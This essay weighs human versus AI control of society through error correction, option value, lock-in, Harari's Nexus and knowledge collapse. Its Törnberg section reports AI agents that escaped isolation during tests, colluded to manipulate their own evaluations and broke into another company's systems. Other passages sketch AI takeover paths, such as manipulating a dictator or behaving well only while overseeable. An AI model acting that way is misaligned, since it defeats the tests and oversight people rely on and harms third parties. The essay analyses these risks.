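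Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to explode with the force of about 6 megatons of TNT. The force was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers could correct their theory because they survived the error. Both groups of physicists also worked in secret, so they lacked much of the criticism that an open society is supposed to provide.

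Extinction is only one of the outcomes Bostrom had in mind. In others, people survive but can never develop further, or a very advanced civilisation slowly loses nearly everything worth valuing. People in such a world might see exactly what had gone wrong and be unable to fix it. This is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to change. It matters especially for AI because an AI-directed future might still have many people in it.

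### What caution costs

Deutsch, though an optimist, accepts much of this. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), he told the podcaster Sam Harris that nothing guarantees the survival of civilisation, and that a single misuse of knowledge might end it. But he disagrees about the remedy. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that the civilisations that failed in the past were too poor and ignorant for caution to have saved them, and that they needed more knowledge. Present knowledge may not be enough for the next danger either, so avoiding new ideas is also a risk. He told Harris that shackling AI systems would hold up the growth of knowledge.

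The ozone story partly supports him. If people had stopped all research in 1935, when refrigerators containing CFCs were already on sale, they would have gone on damaging the ozone layer without satellites to measure the damage or substitutes for CFCs.

Deutsch's reply is weaker if most of the danger comes from new knowledge. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the total risk for this century at 1 in 6. These are educated guesses, but if they are roughly right, people have far more to fear from their own inventions than from asteroids. Deutsch can fairly answer that nuclear weapons already exist, and that stopping research now would leave people without new defences against them.

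A government could slow down only the most dangerous projects, such as AI systems that nobody knows how to control, while speeding up vaccines. Deutsch doubts that anyone can pick projects this reliably. He told Joseph Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that nobody in 1900 would have looked to uranium for a new supply of electricity. This is a good reason to leave most research free, but it gives little reason to rush any particular project, since people would still have discovered uranium's use after a delay of a few years.

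Deutsch also complained to Walker about people who ask for the probability that AI will end civilisation. Anyone who answers "one in a million" has lost the argument, he thinks, because the other side will call the loss infinite and demand precautions, however extreme. He is right that this follows if the loss is infinite, but a loss can be enormous and still finite. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. That would justify spending a great deal on safety, but not giving up a technology that would save a million lives. The figure is much higher for those who, like Bostrom, also count the people who would never be born.

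He thinks such probabilities are meaningless anyway, because they describe what is in somebody's head. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied in the same conversation that people who bet on their forecasts find out how good they are. But nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will end. For this question, invented numbers are useful mainly for seeing how an argument works.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

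In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out when it is worth putting off a decision that can't be undone. They studied decisions about wild land, such as whether a government should flood a valley for a dam. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more willing to wait than the average costs and benefits alone would justify, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks.

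Suppose the dam is worth 100, and the untouched valley is equally likely to turn out to be worth 40 or 140. The valley's average value is 90, so building now looks better than preserving it. If the government waits until it knows the valley's value, it can build the dam and get 100 if the valley is worth 40, or keep the valley if it is worth 140. The average result is 120, which is 20 better than building now, and this 20 is the option value. If waiting costs 5, the government still gains 15. If it learns nothing, or ignores what it learns, it loses the 5.

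Handing control to AI systems would be like building the dam, because humans couldn't take it back. If they keep control, they can still give it up later. This difference is the best answer to the simple count in which humans leave 20 mistakes uncorrected and AI systems leave only 10. Nobody knows such numbers beforehand, and they could easily be the other way round. While humans stay in control, they can watch how well AI systems do and trust them with more if they deserve it.

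Ord applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. The forum post *what is existential security* quotes his three-phase plan. People would first reach a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. They would then hold a "long reflection" to argue about what kind of future is worth having, and only afterwards try to achieve it. MacAskill made a similar proposal in *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks people today are probably making serious moral mistakes, as earlier generations did with slavery, and should not make their present values permanent.

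On Ord's timescale, humanity would lose little by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach every year, but *The Precipice* describes the relative loss as "rather slow". If it were one part in a billion each year, a thousand-year wait would lose one part in a million. People alive now have more to lose. About 60 million people die every year, and a long delay would be terrible if advanced AI could have saved many of them. But the long reflection would only have to delay irreversible choices. It would not have to hold up medicine, because a cure for malaria doesn't stop anyone from changing their mind later.

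It is harder to see who would make everybody wait. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that enforcing the wait would take something like a world government, which might never give up its power. Deutsch's account of static societies also suggests that a society that forbids certain steps for centuries may start to discourage the thoughts that lead to them. Ord wants people to encourage rigorous debate now, so that true ideas have a better chance of spreading, but a society could lose that habit during a long wait. The reflection might be short if AI systems could do a thousand years of philosophy in a week, but people who simply accepted the results would hold them as what Mill called dead dogma, without understanding the reasons for them.

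### Where the option is worth least

The reasoning so far amounts to a formula:

value of keeping control = chance the present course is wrong × chance the error is found and acted on × loss avoided − cost of waiting

It is easy to misuse, because a society's chance of being wrong is connected to its chance of correcting its errors. Suppose half of all possible future societies are reflective. They are wrong 20 percent of the time and correct 80 percent of their errors. The other half are wrong 80 percent of the time and correct only 5 percent of theirs.

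| | Chance of being wrong | Chance of correcting an error | Chance of being wrong and correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective society | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Unreflective society | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Average | 50% | 42.5% | 10% |

Multiplying the first two averages suggests that keeping control would avoid 21 percent of the possible loss. The true figure is 10 percent, the average of 16 and 4. The multiplication assumes a society that is average in both respects, but the societies that go wrong most often also seldom correct themselves. If waiting does harm equal to 15 percent of the possible loss, keeping control looks worthwhile only on the wrong calculation.

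*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a related argument, that humanity should avoid extinction because survivors could end civilisation later if it turned out badly. The essay argues that people in a truly terrible future would probably lack the power or the wish to do so, because a world whose people could reflect and cooperate that well would not be so terrible. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who think most of the expected harm lies in futures run by indifferent or malicious agents. Lukas Gloor, also quoted there, points out that people's main worry is not a future run by careful people who are willing to change course.

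The illustration supports this. Unreflective societies account for 38 of the 40 percentage points of uncorrected error, but four-fifths of the benefit comes from reflective societies, which were in much less danger.

A defender of option value can answer that societies get more than one chance. If unreflective societies correct 5 percent of their remaining errors in every generation, they will have corrected 40 percent after ten. By then the reflective ones will have corrected nearly all of theirs, and the share of the loss avoided rises from 10 to 26 percent. This is roughly how admirers of open societies describe the end of slavery. But later corrections don't help people who have already died, and the calculation assumes that the chance of correcting an error stays at 5 percent. A society that has kept an error for nine generations is probably one of the stubborn ones, so its chance in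 the tenth is likely to be lower.

Gloor accepts that option value still matters somewhat, because later generations will know more and even a careful society will have some dangers left to reduce. A reader commenting under the essay is less hopeful, saying that careful humans might still approve of cruel punishments or accept vast suffering for some other goal. If so, an option is worth much less to people who don't share the values of whoever uses it.

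A better reply, in the case of AI, is that an unreflective society that handed over control would probably have built its AI systems to pursue its own mistaken aims, or built them carelessly. Its 5 percent chance of correction would then shrink to whatever chance the machines had of correcting themselves. Handing over control would help only if the machines turned out wiser than the people who made them, and a bad ruler would try to prevent that. The objection therefore gives a reason to value human control less, but it doesn't show that bad societies would do better to give it up.

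Raising the correction rate by ten percentage points in unreflective societies avoids 4 percent of the loss, while the same increase in reflective societies avoids only 1 percent. This difference affects what people should work on. Keeping formal authority over AI does little good if a society can't recognize its own mistakes.

### Copying a goal exactly

Societies get more chances to correct their mistakes only if one generation can't bind all the later ones. So far none has been able to, because rulers died, their successors wanted other things, and foreign armies invaded. The Nazis said their Reich would last a thousand years, and it lasted 12. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would remove these limits. Unlike Deutsch, they use the term for any AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think that institutions run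 by such systems could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Such an institution would have to preserve its founders' wishes. Books are not enough, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AI system could spend a long time learning the founders' wishes, and people could consult it whenever a new question came up. To keep the system unchanged, engineers would use digital error correction, which here means copying data exactly. The simplest method is to store several copies of everything and use the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of damage before the next check, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would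 keep them far enough apart that a single meteor could not hit them all.

Storing an AI system exactly does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay constant, because it has to learn about the world to act in it, and what it learns might change its goals. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests restarting the original system for important decisions. Several copies could receive the facts in different orders and compare their verdicts, and fresh copies could supervise those that had been running for a long time. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could keep them away from it or, in the extreme case, put a stop to philosophy.

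This kind of error correction is almost the opposite of criticism. It treats every departure from the original as damage and repairs it, while a critic asks whether the original was right. If the Americans of 1787 had been able to preserve their Constitution this way, consulting the original system would be like conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, to use MacAskill's comparison. Madison called slavery an evil but owned slaves until he died, and a perfect copy of him would presumably be no more willing to free them today.

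Exact copying could also protect criticism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention institutions that resist every change except those that people vote for or reach through moral reflection. Preserving such a rule would make it harder for a would-be dictator to cancel elections. But their definition of lock-in doesn't separate good cases from bad ones. They call a feature of the world locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. By that standard, a society that listens to its critics but is seldom persuaded can be as locked in as one that has silenced them. The difference matters for correcting errors because a good argument could still change the first society.

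*AGI and Lock-in* claims only that all this is feasible, and leaves open how likely it is. Its case for exact storage is strong. Whether AI systems would keep their goals while they learned is less certain, and people would first have to find a reliable way of giving them the intended goals. Deutsch would add that static institutions eventually fail, but that could take a very long time. At Ord's rate of 1 in 10,000 per century, even a civilisation no tougher than the present one would have a 37 percent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years, and nuclear-powered machines could keep running through the darkness after an asteroid strike. An institution that had banned new ideas would be badly prepared for unfamiliar threats. But if it took 100,000 years to collapse, thousands of generations would already have lived under it.

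### Choices that people could make permanent

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill lists coming events that could lock in the course of the future, and humans could bring about nearly all of them without any AI system disobeying anyone. Rulers might live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy himself, every soldier and policeman could have been a copy of him. People might edit their own minds so that no evidence could ever change their religious or political beliefs. The first groups to settle other star systems might keep them permanently if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack.

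People may also be able to choose the values of the next generation of children or AI systems. A dictator could then have citizens who sincerely loved the regime, and would not need to spy on them. Correction would fail at the first step, because nobody would notice anything wrong.

Some of these changes would matter more than others. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in other ways. Losing all outside rivals looks more serious. Galileo could publish in Leiden because the Inquisition did not govern the Netherlands. If one country or alliance dominated the world, critics would have nowhere else to publish.

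A regime wouldn't need all the technology for lock-in at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for ten years and uses them to make itself secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each of these periods. It has a 59 percent chance of surviving the first five, which cover 310 years, but it is certain to fall eventually. If it can instead halve the risk each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, it has an 81 percent chance of never falling. On this view, the last good opportunity to stop a lock-in might come long before anybody could see that it was permanent.

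MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgment, and it depends on AGI arriving within decades and enormously speeding up technological progress. He argues convincingly that many rulers would try to make their power permanent, since history is full of purges. It is less clear that they would succeed, because everyone who has tried so far has failed. He answers that politics could still become stable, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles. But friction stops the ball, and nobody has yet seen the technologies that are supposed to stabilize politics.

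His list is still a problem for anyone who wants human control in order to keep options open. A robot army that obeyed a general's every order would be fully under human control, and the general could use it to take away everyone else's options. The formula for option value leaves this out because it treats humanity as a single decision-maker that either keeps or loses control.

Preventing such outcomes may take rules that are hard to change, such as a ban on anyone building an army of that kind. This resembles Popper's problem with tolerance, since a society that keeps every option open also allows someone to close the others. MacAskill thinks countries might use AI systems to enforce treaties, and that these treaties need not last forever. Two countries could agree to ban a weapon for twenty years, after which the ban would lapse unless both renewed it. That would keep the choice open,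 as long as neither country had gained an unbeatable advantage in the meantime.

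## Whether the argument favours humans or only openness

Humans who control AI could use it to silence every critic, as a general could with an army of obedient robots. So the history of error correction might be a reason only to keep society open, whether or not humans are in charge. In *Nexus* (2024), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari defends both openness and human control.

### Harari's case

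Harari thinks of societies as networks that carry information. He told the editor Nathan Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that in a dictatorship all information goes to one centre, which makes all the decisions. In a democracy, companies, associations and private citizens make most decisions, and "self-correcting mechanisms" can undo the centre's mistakes. He includes courts and a free press among these mechanisms, along with elections, because a ruler who controls the courts and the press can hold an election every four years and always win 90 percent of the vote.

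*Out of the loop* (Australian Book Review, 2024) explains Harari's view that science also corrects itself, because scientists review and repeat each other's work, while religions that consider their holy book infallible keep even its harmful rules. *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"* (Johnson, 2025) describes Harari's contrast between the Bible and the American Constitution. The Tenth Commandment tells people not to covet a neighbour's slaves, which implies that owning slaves is acceptable, and believers cannot amend it. The Constitution begins with "We the People", and its fifth article explains how people can change it. But Americans had that article for 76 years, and fought a civil war, before they used it to abolish slavery.

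Harari has less faith than Mill in discussion alone. He told Gardels that truth takes work to find and is often unpleasant, while fiction is easy to produce and can be as flattering as its author likes. If people just publish more, fiction will prevail, as it did when early printers spread stories about witches. He concludes that societies have to fund universities, newspapers and courts to do the work of finding out what is true. This is close to Peirce's view that people must check a discussion against something outside it.

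He gives several reasons to expect AI to weaken correction. He argues that the Soviet Union failed because the people at its centre could not process all the information they received. AI systems improve with more data, so a government might now expect central control to work. But AI systems still make mistakes, and nobody would be able to correct what he calls a "Leninist AI". Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future* reports his view that voters in democracies cannot hold leaders to account for decisions that computers make in ways hardly anyone understands. He also does not believe people could switch AI off. If they discovered a big mistake after AI had spread through every hospital, school and army, they could not close all of those down.

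Harari also doubts that AI systems would notice their own errors. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. Facebook's algorithms had been promoting posts that stirred up hatred of the Rohingya, because such posts held people's attention. Many humans raised the alarm, but the algorithms didn't. According to *AI futures* (2026), this is why he thinks a superintelligent AI would not correct itself either.

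The example is weaker than it looks. A program that ranks posts by how much attention they get could not have warned anyone about anything, so we can learn little from it about systems that can read a post and explain what is wrong with it. Humans controlled Facebook the whole time, and they were too slow to act on the warnings they received, as the company admitted in 2018. The freedom of people outside the company to complain did help, but too late for the victims.

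### What his critics say

In *The Doom Nexus* (2025), the historian Niall Ferguson dismisses Yuval Noah Harari's alarm about AI as the product of shallow scholarship. *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in *Reason*, objects to his description of science as a set of institutions that reward scepticism and innovation, because a department of moral philosophers would fit that description but makes no objective progress. It also complains that Harari assumes bad trends will continue and nobody will find countermeasures. This is an odd assumption in a book about self-correction, because if democracies are good at fixing mistakes, they should be able to fix some of the mistakes they make with AI.

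Johnson, who writes software manuals for a living, thinks software companies already correct their errors. They release a product, collect complaints and release a better one a few weeks later. When OpenAI made ChatGPT colder in version 5, users protested, and the company restored the warmth in version 5.1. This process does correct errors, but only those that customers dislike. Drivers were happy with leaded petrol, and people who enjoy a flattering chatbot will not ask the company to make it more critical.

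A blog post, *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4*, finds "more faith than rigour" in Harari's trust in human institutions. Slavery and failed replications give that charge some support. The post adds that Harari would insist on human oversight even if another arrangement proved better. He compares an open society under human direction with a centralised one under AI. These differ in both openness and who is in charge, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

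### Four kinds of society

| | Humans direct it | AI systems direct it |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Critics can speak and voters can remove the government, as in Hungary in April 2026 | Many AI systems criticise each other and can replace the ones in charge, but humans cannot overrule them |
| **Closed** | A ruler silences critics, as Mao did in 1959 | One system, or a group of its copies, makes the decisions and nobody can replace it |

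Popper's criterion rules out a closed society governed by an AI, however wise the AI is, but it rules out Mao's China for the same reason. The AI might well do less harm at first, since it would probably have accurate figures for the grain harvest, which Mao lacked during the Great Leap Forward. But an AI ruler might never die, whereas Mao died in 1976 and his successors changed course.

Closed human societies may also be the easiest ones for AI systems to take over. Harari observes that dozens of Roman emperors lost power to generals, relatives and other subordinates, but none to a democratic revolution. A dictator's AI adviser would be another such subordinate, and it could control the country by manipulating just one frightened man. In an open society it would have to deceive many people who distrust each other. So even someone who cares only about human control has a reason to want openness.

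The hard comparison is between an open society run by humans and one run by AI systems. AI systems that can vote each other out of office without violence seem to meet Popper's criterion, but that depends on whose votes count. In 1850 white men in Mississippi could criticise and remove their governor, but this did nothing for the slaves. Humans in an open AI society might be in a similar position, under rulers who could be voted out but never needed human consent. The longest-lasting errors of liberal societies mostly hurt people for whom nobody influential would speak. Humans therefore have a good reason to keep a share of power even if machines are better at finding mistakes. The same reasoning would give AI systems a claim to a share if, as Deutsch believes, some of them will be persons.

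### Critics who make the same mistake

Critics are useful to each other because they overlook different things. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 95 percent of errors and a human reviewer catches 50 percent. If every copy of the AI misses the same 5 percent, a thousand copies together will still miss 5 percent. Ten such humans, if they miss errors independently, will together miss about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, makes the related point that AI "doesn't know what it doesn't know", so errors would persist if it displaced all other sources of information.

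Real people's mistakes are not independent either. Eight of the nine judges in *Buck v. Bell* made the same mistake, and so did most educated people of their class. Five AI systems that each missed 5 percent of errors, independently of one another, would together miss about three in ten million. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument for variety than for humans. Since people and machines learn in such different ways, people will probably go on noticing some things that every AI system misses. That is a good reason to keep them as critics, but it does not show that they should make the final decision.

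Copying also makes it harder to remove a bad ruler. When British voters dismiss a prime minister, they get somebody with different ideas. If they replaced an AI minister with another copy of the same system, nothing would change. An open AI society would need several truly different systems and a way to stop the most successful one from filling every post with its copies.

### Rules for an open AI society

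The most detailed sketch of how AI systems might correct each other concerns a scientific community. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes seven principles for populations of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Several of these principles address weaknesses in human science that the replication projects exposed.

Törnberg wants to reward the checking that human researchers neglect. The people who operate AI agents would earn credits when their agents review other work, and would spend credits to publish. Replications and successful challenges would earn rewards too. Reviewers would come from different operators and, if possible, different families of models, and would record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Editors would keep their authority only while they performed well, and authors could appeal to someone independent.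 Publication would be provisional. If a finding came into doubt, the record would show which later papers relied on it.

AI agents might do much of this better than people. They can repeat an analysis in minutes, and they have no careers to protect. Törnberg cites an October 2026 working paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington whose title states that AI reviews of articles "dominate human peer reviews at their best". Researchers could also test the rules themselves by giving identical groups of agents the same problems under different rules and comparing how many errors each group corrects. Deutsch told Tyler Cowen that nobody can run controlled experiments on electoral systems. Such experiments would be possible with AI agents, though rules that work for agents may not work for people.

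Törnberg acknowledges that each rule can also go wrong. Agents might write shallow reviews to collect credits, or trade favourable ones, and an appeal would help little if the judges share the editor's bias. He has started a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, that applies five of the principles, but so far the scheme is mostly a plan for experiments.

The best-known case of AI agents organising themselves is discouraging. In July 2026 OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents through cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. They then worked together to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to learn how the tests worked. The agents had no careers to protect, but evidently this did not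 make them disinterested. They behaved rather like Chinese officials who falsified harvest reports, and they interfered with testing, the third step of correction. One incident under poor rules doesn't show what agents would do under good ones, but nobody has even this much evidence of an open AI society that works.

Törnberg's sixth principle gives humans authority over the goals and over which risks are acceptable, and makes them accountable to the people affected. Human operators are responsible for misconduct, because agents are so easy to copy or replace that punishing one may achieve nothing. The scheme therefore describes an open society assisted by AI, not one in which AI systems govern themselves. Without the humans, it would need another way to enforce the rules and another way to judge the goals. Experiments can show whether agents pursue the goals they have, but not whether those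 goals are right.

### Losing openness and getting it back

Human control does not guarantee openness. At the end of 2025 there were more autocracies than democracies, all ruled by humans. If AI systems were much better than humans at keeping a society open, the argument from error correction would seem to favour handing control to them. Some invented numbers show what that conclusion would depend on.

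| | Chance that an open society closes, per generation | Chance that a closed one reopens, per generation | Chance of being open after 10 generations | Chance of being open after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control, as in the past | 20% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| AI direction | 1% | 0% | 90% | 37% |
| Human control, with rulers who use AI to stay in power for good | 20% | 0% | 11% | Almost 0% |

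All three societies start open. The society in the first row closes often but also recovers, so in the long run it is open 60 percent of the time. The AI-directed society is twenty times less likely to close, but it can't recover, and after about 50 generations it is less likely to be open than the first. Its chance of closing would have to be far below 1 percent to make up for this over thousands of years. Nobody knows the true figure, and an AI-directed society might never be open at all.

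The last row is the most troubling for defenders of human control. If AI freed rulers from the limits that brought earlier ones down, human control would be the worst of the three. The argument therefore favours humans only while they can remove one another from power. People who want to keep humans in charge have a strong reason to restrict what any one human can do with AI.

### Barnett on impartial ethics

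Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, attributes the preference for humans to a bias towards our own species. He is responding to people who want to delay advanced AI because they think even a small risk to humanity's whole future outweighs the benefits of getting the technology sooner. Barnett argues that this reasoning works for an asteroid, which would leave nobody to build a future, but that AI systems that replaced humans could build a civilisation of their own, perhaps with just as much happiness in it. In his view, someone who gives equal weight to every being that can feel has no reason to assume that this civilisation would be worse. He compares the change to one generation replacing another.

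He does not want humans to die and accepts that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but he points out that those same people may need AI to cure their diseases. He thinks that, for their sake, speeding up AI makes more sense than delaying it if the risk of extinction is fairly low, for instance below about 15 percent.

One reply is that AI systems may feel nothing, in which case their civilisation would have no value for anyone. Another is that they may care about the wrong things. Barnett answers that his opponents seldom give evidence for either claim, and that an AI civilisation could as easily be better than ours as worse. When critics say it would be worse by the standards of "our values", he asks whose values they mean, since humans disagree about nearly everything. He recommends suspending judgment.

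He has a point about the burden of proof, but suspending judgment is a poor reason for making an irreversible choice. The reasoning about the dam applies here too. If a human civilisation is worth 100 and an AI one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 200, an impartial person who had to choose today would have no preference, but waiting to learn the AI civilisation's value before choosing would raise the average result to 150. AI systems in charge could also learn more and hand control back, but nobody could force them to, and it would be impossible if humans had died out.

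Barnett's charge of bias is more damaging here than in his own argument, because humans would be deciding whether to give up their own power. Slave owners in Parliament, for example, were slow to accept the case for abolition. If humans handed over power in only one in five of the cases where an impartial judge would tell them to, the average would fall from 150 to 110. On these figures, keeping the option would still be worth something, but much less than its defenders suppose, even before counting what is lost by waiting.

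### Handing over in steps that people can undo

Many people who worry about AI do not want humans to rule for ever. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should prevent companies from building AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and should encourage powerful tools instead. But he accepts that humanity may eventually choose to create more independent systems, which might act as wise benefactors. He thinks people should do so only when they have the scientific understanding and institutions to do it safely, and that humanity as a whole should decide deliberately, because the choice could not be reversed.

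A more gradual version would transfer control in steps that people can reverse. Ministers might let an AI system set the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals for five years, after which its authority would lapse unless they renewed it. If the ozone layer recovered faster than expected, they could extend the system's authority to other pollutants. This would be piecemeal reform of the kind Popper advocated, and it would produce evidence about AI judgment that nobody has today.

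Taking only reversible steps cannot lead all the way to an AI-directed future, because the last step, after which humans could no longer overrule the machines, is irreversible by definition. Someone who insists on reversible steps therefore favours human control with a great deal of delegation. Evidence from earlier steps would also be least reliable for the last one, because a system that behaves well while people can overrule it may behave differently once they can't, as many elected leaders have after gaining control of the courts.

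A step may also be harder to undo than it looked. If each of twenty independent steps has a 95 percent chance of being reversible, there is a 36 percent chance that all of them are. The officials who used to set the limits will have retired without trained replacements. A government could guard against this by regularly taking back a delegated task for a month, as hospitals test their emergency generators, and by delegating nothing further until the test succeeded.

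Somebody would have to judge whether each step had gone well. The companies that sell AI systems would profit from a favourable verdict, and governments that had cut their staff would find an unfavourable one expensive. AI systems could judge, but they might miss the same errors as the system under review. No procedure exists for humanity as a whole to decide, though that sounds fairest. The closest precedent may be the Montreal Protocol, and it took 22 years for every member of the United Nations to ratify it.

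Hanazawa, in *Lessons from the Invention of Law*, an essay written with Anthropic's Claude, suggests asking the judges the narrower question of whether anyone can still object to an AI system's decisions and get them changed. People may be able to agree on this, even though they will never agree on whether the decisions are right. Hanazawa would let AI systems testify on the question, like expert witnesses, but not decide it. If objections built up without being resolved, a review would start, and no official could prevent it. This is a better question than whether AI is wise enough to rule, because much of it concerns facts that a court could check, such as how many appeals succeeded and whether the last attempt to take back a task worked.

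The judges would still need information, and Hanazawa sees the main danger there. Printing presses and the internet were each used in only some of the steps of correction, whereas AI systems can select the evidence, suggest objections, help weigh them and draft the new rule. People might then believe they were still correcting their mistakes after they had lost the ability to. A panel that relied on one AI system for all of this could not judge independently whether to trust that system with more responsibility.

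## What AI is doing to shared knowledge and public debate

People already use AI in the first three steps of correction, though a panel that relied on a single AI system for everything would be an extreme case. They ask chatbots what is happening in the world, get help with what they write, and use AI to check other people's claims. Humans still make the decisions in an AI-assisted society, so its ability to correct errors depends largely on whether they keep noticing errors, speaking up and testing claims at least as well as before. The most developed argument that people might do these things less well comes from economics, and it applies even when the AI's advice is excellent.

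### How good advice could drain shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model with two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everybody. Personal knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. In the model, personal knowledge has no value without general knowledge, because a doctor who has recorded every symptom still can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

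People usually acquire both kinds of knowledge at once. A programmer who spends a day tracking down a fault wants to fix her own program, but she also learns something about the software that others could use, and she may post it online. She spends all the time herself but gets only a small part of the wider benefit. General knowledge therefore grows as a by-product of private effort, and even without AI, people put in less effort than would be best for everyone.

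Then an AI system starts telling her what is wrong with her program. The more accurate it is, the less she gains by working the problem out, so she stops trying so hard. This is sensible of her, since she gets a good answer for less work. But she also adds less to the general stock, which needs constant topping up because new software and new diseases keep appearing. The stock follows a simple rule:

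1 / new stock = 1 / (old stock + what effort adds) + change in the world

With an old stock of 4, a contribution of 1 and a change of 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the stock of knowledge stays at 4. If AI advice permanently halves the contribution, the stock settles at about 2.9. If people stop contributing altogether, the stock falls to 0.8 after twenty rounds.

The decline also reinforces itself. A programmer benefits from studying her own program only if she understands software well enough to use what she finds. As general knowledge shrinks, private effort becomes less useful, so people put in even less.

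### When knowledge collapses

Whether the stock settles at a lower level or vanishes depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. If an already small stock halves, people need only a quarter as much effort to maintain it, because there is less to go out of date. But the reward for effort also falls, by about 29 percent. If effort responds with an elasticity of 2, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the reward cuts effort by about 2 percent, effort halves. That is more than the quarter needed, so the stock recovers. If the elasticity is above 4, effort falls below a quarter and the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 6, for example, effort falls to an eighth.

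Above that line, a society keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts with more than a threshold amount, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the threshold, and beyond a certain accuracy every society loses all its general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues call this loss knowledge collapse. The AI still gives accurate advice about each case, but nobody has the general knowledge needed to make the advice useful.

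An elasticity of 4 is high. Economists' estimates of how working hours respond to pay mostly lie below 1, though people may give up working things out for themselves more readily than they give up paid work. Nobody has measured the elasticity for that kind of effort, so nobody knows how likely collapse is. The milder result holds at any elasticity. More accurate personal advice lowers the stock of general knowledge, and beyond some point the loss outweighs the benefit.

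### Making AI worse on purpose

In the model, a regulator may do good by making AI advice less accurate. If general knowledge has already declined, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge, and then allow advice up to a permanent cap on accuracy.

The cap on accuracy would give today's patients worse advice for the sake of later ones. It would also be hard to set. In the model, the ideal accuracy for a society prone to collapse, in which very many people share knowledge, is more than 80 percent of the level at which knowledge disappears. A regulator aiming for the ideal would be close to that level without knowing the elasticity that determines it.

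A cap would also interfere with correction, and Mill's objection to censorship applies to it almost unchanged. A government with the power to blur answers could use it to hide its failures, and citizens would struggle to tell whether an answer was vague to make them think or to keep them ignorant.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no company wants to degrade its own product, and that a worldwide limit on AI accuracy would require countries to agree on how to measure it and then to trust each other. They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better, for instance by helping people publish what they learn. In the model this always helps, but its returns diminish quickly. In very large pools, the AI accuracy a society can tolerate rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge, so going from a million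 people to a billion gains no more than going from a thousand to a million.

### What the model leaves out

Everyone in the model learns for private gain. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins objects that real societies also contain older experts who teach and maintain standards whether or not they benefit. She borrows the idea from anthropologists, who found that in every human population they studied, about a third of adult women were past childbearing age but still productive, and put much of their effort into keeping younger relatives alive. If even a few people maintain knowledge without needing a private reward, the stock of knowledge can't fall to zero. Robbins would therefore pay senior doctors, lawyers and engineers to check and correct AI output, instead of making that output less precise.

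Acemoglu and colleagues support her claim about zero by showing mathematically that any steady source of knowledge that doesn't depend on private effort prevents total collapse. But society may still get stuck at a low level of knowledge, and it would be bad enough if the medical profession forgot most of what it knew.

The source they had in mind was AI itself. Kallel and El Louadi consider the main model weakest in its assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had already added a great deal, and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make the assumption untenable for mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can make discoveries where a machine can check the results, but they defend their assumption for fields where checking is slow or expensive. These include most of medicine, law and politics,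 where societies have also kept their worst errors longest.

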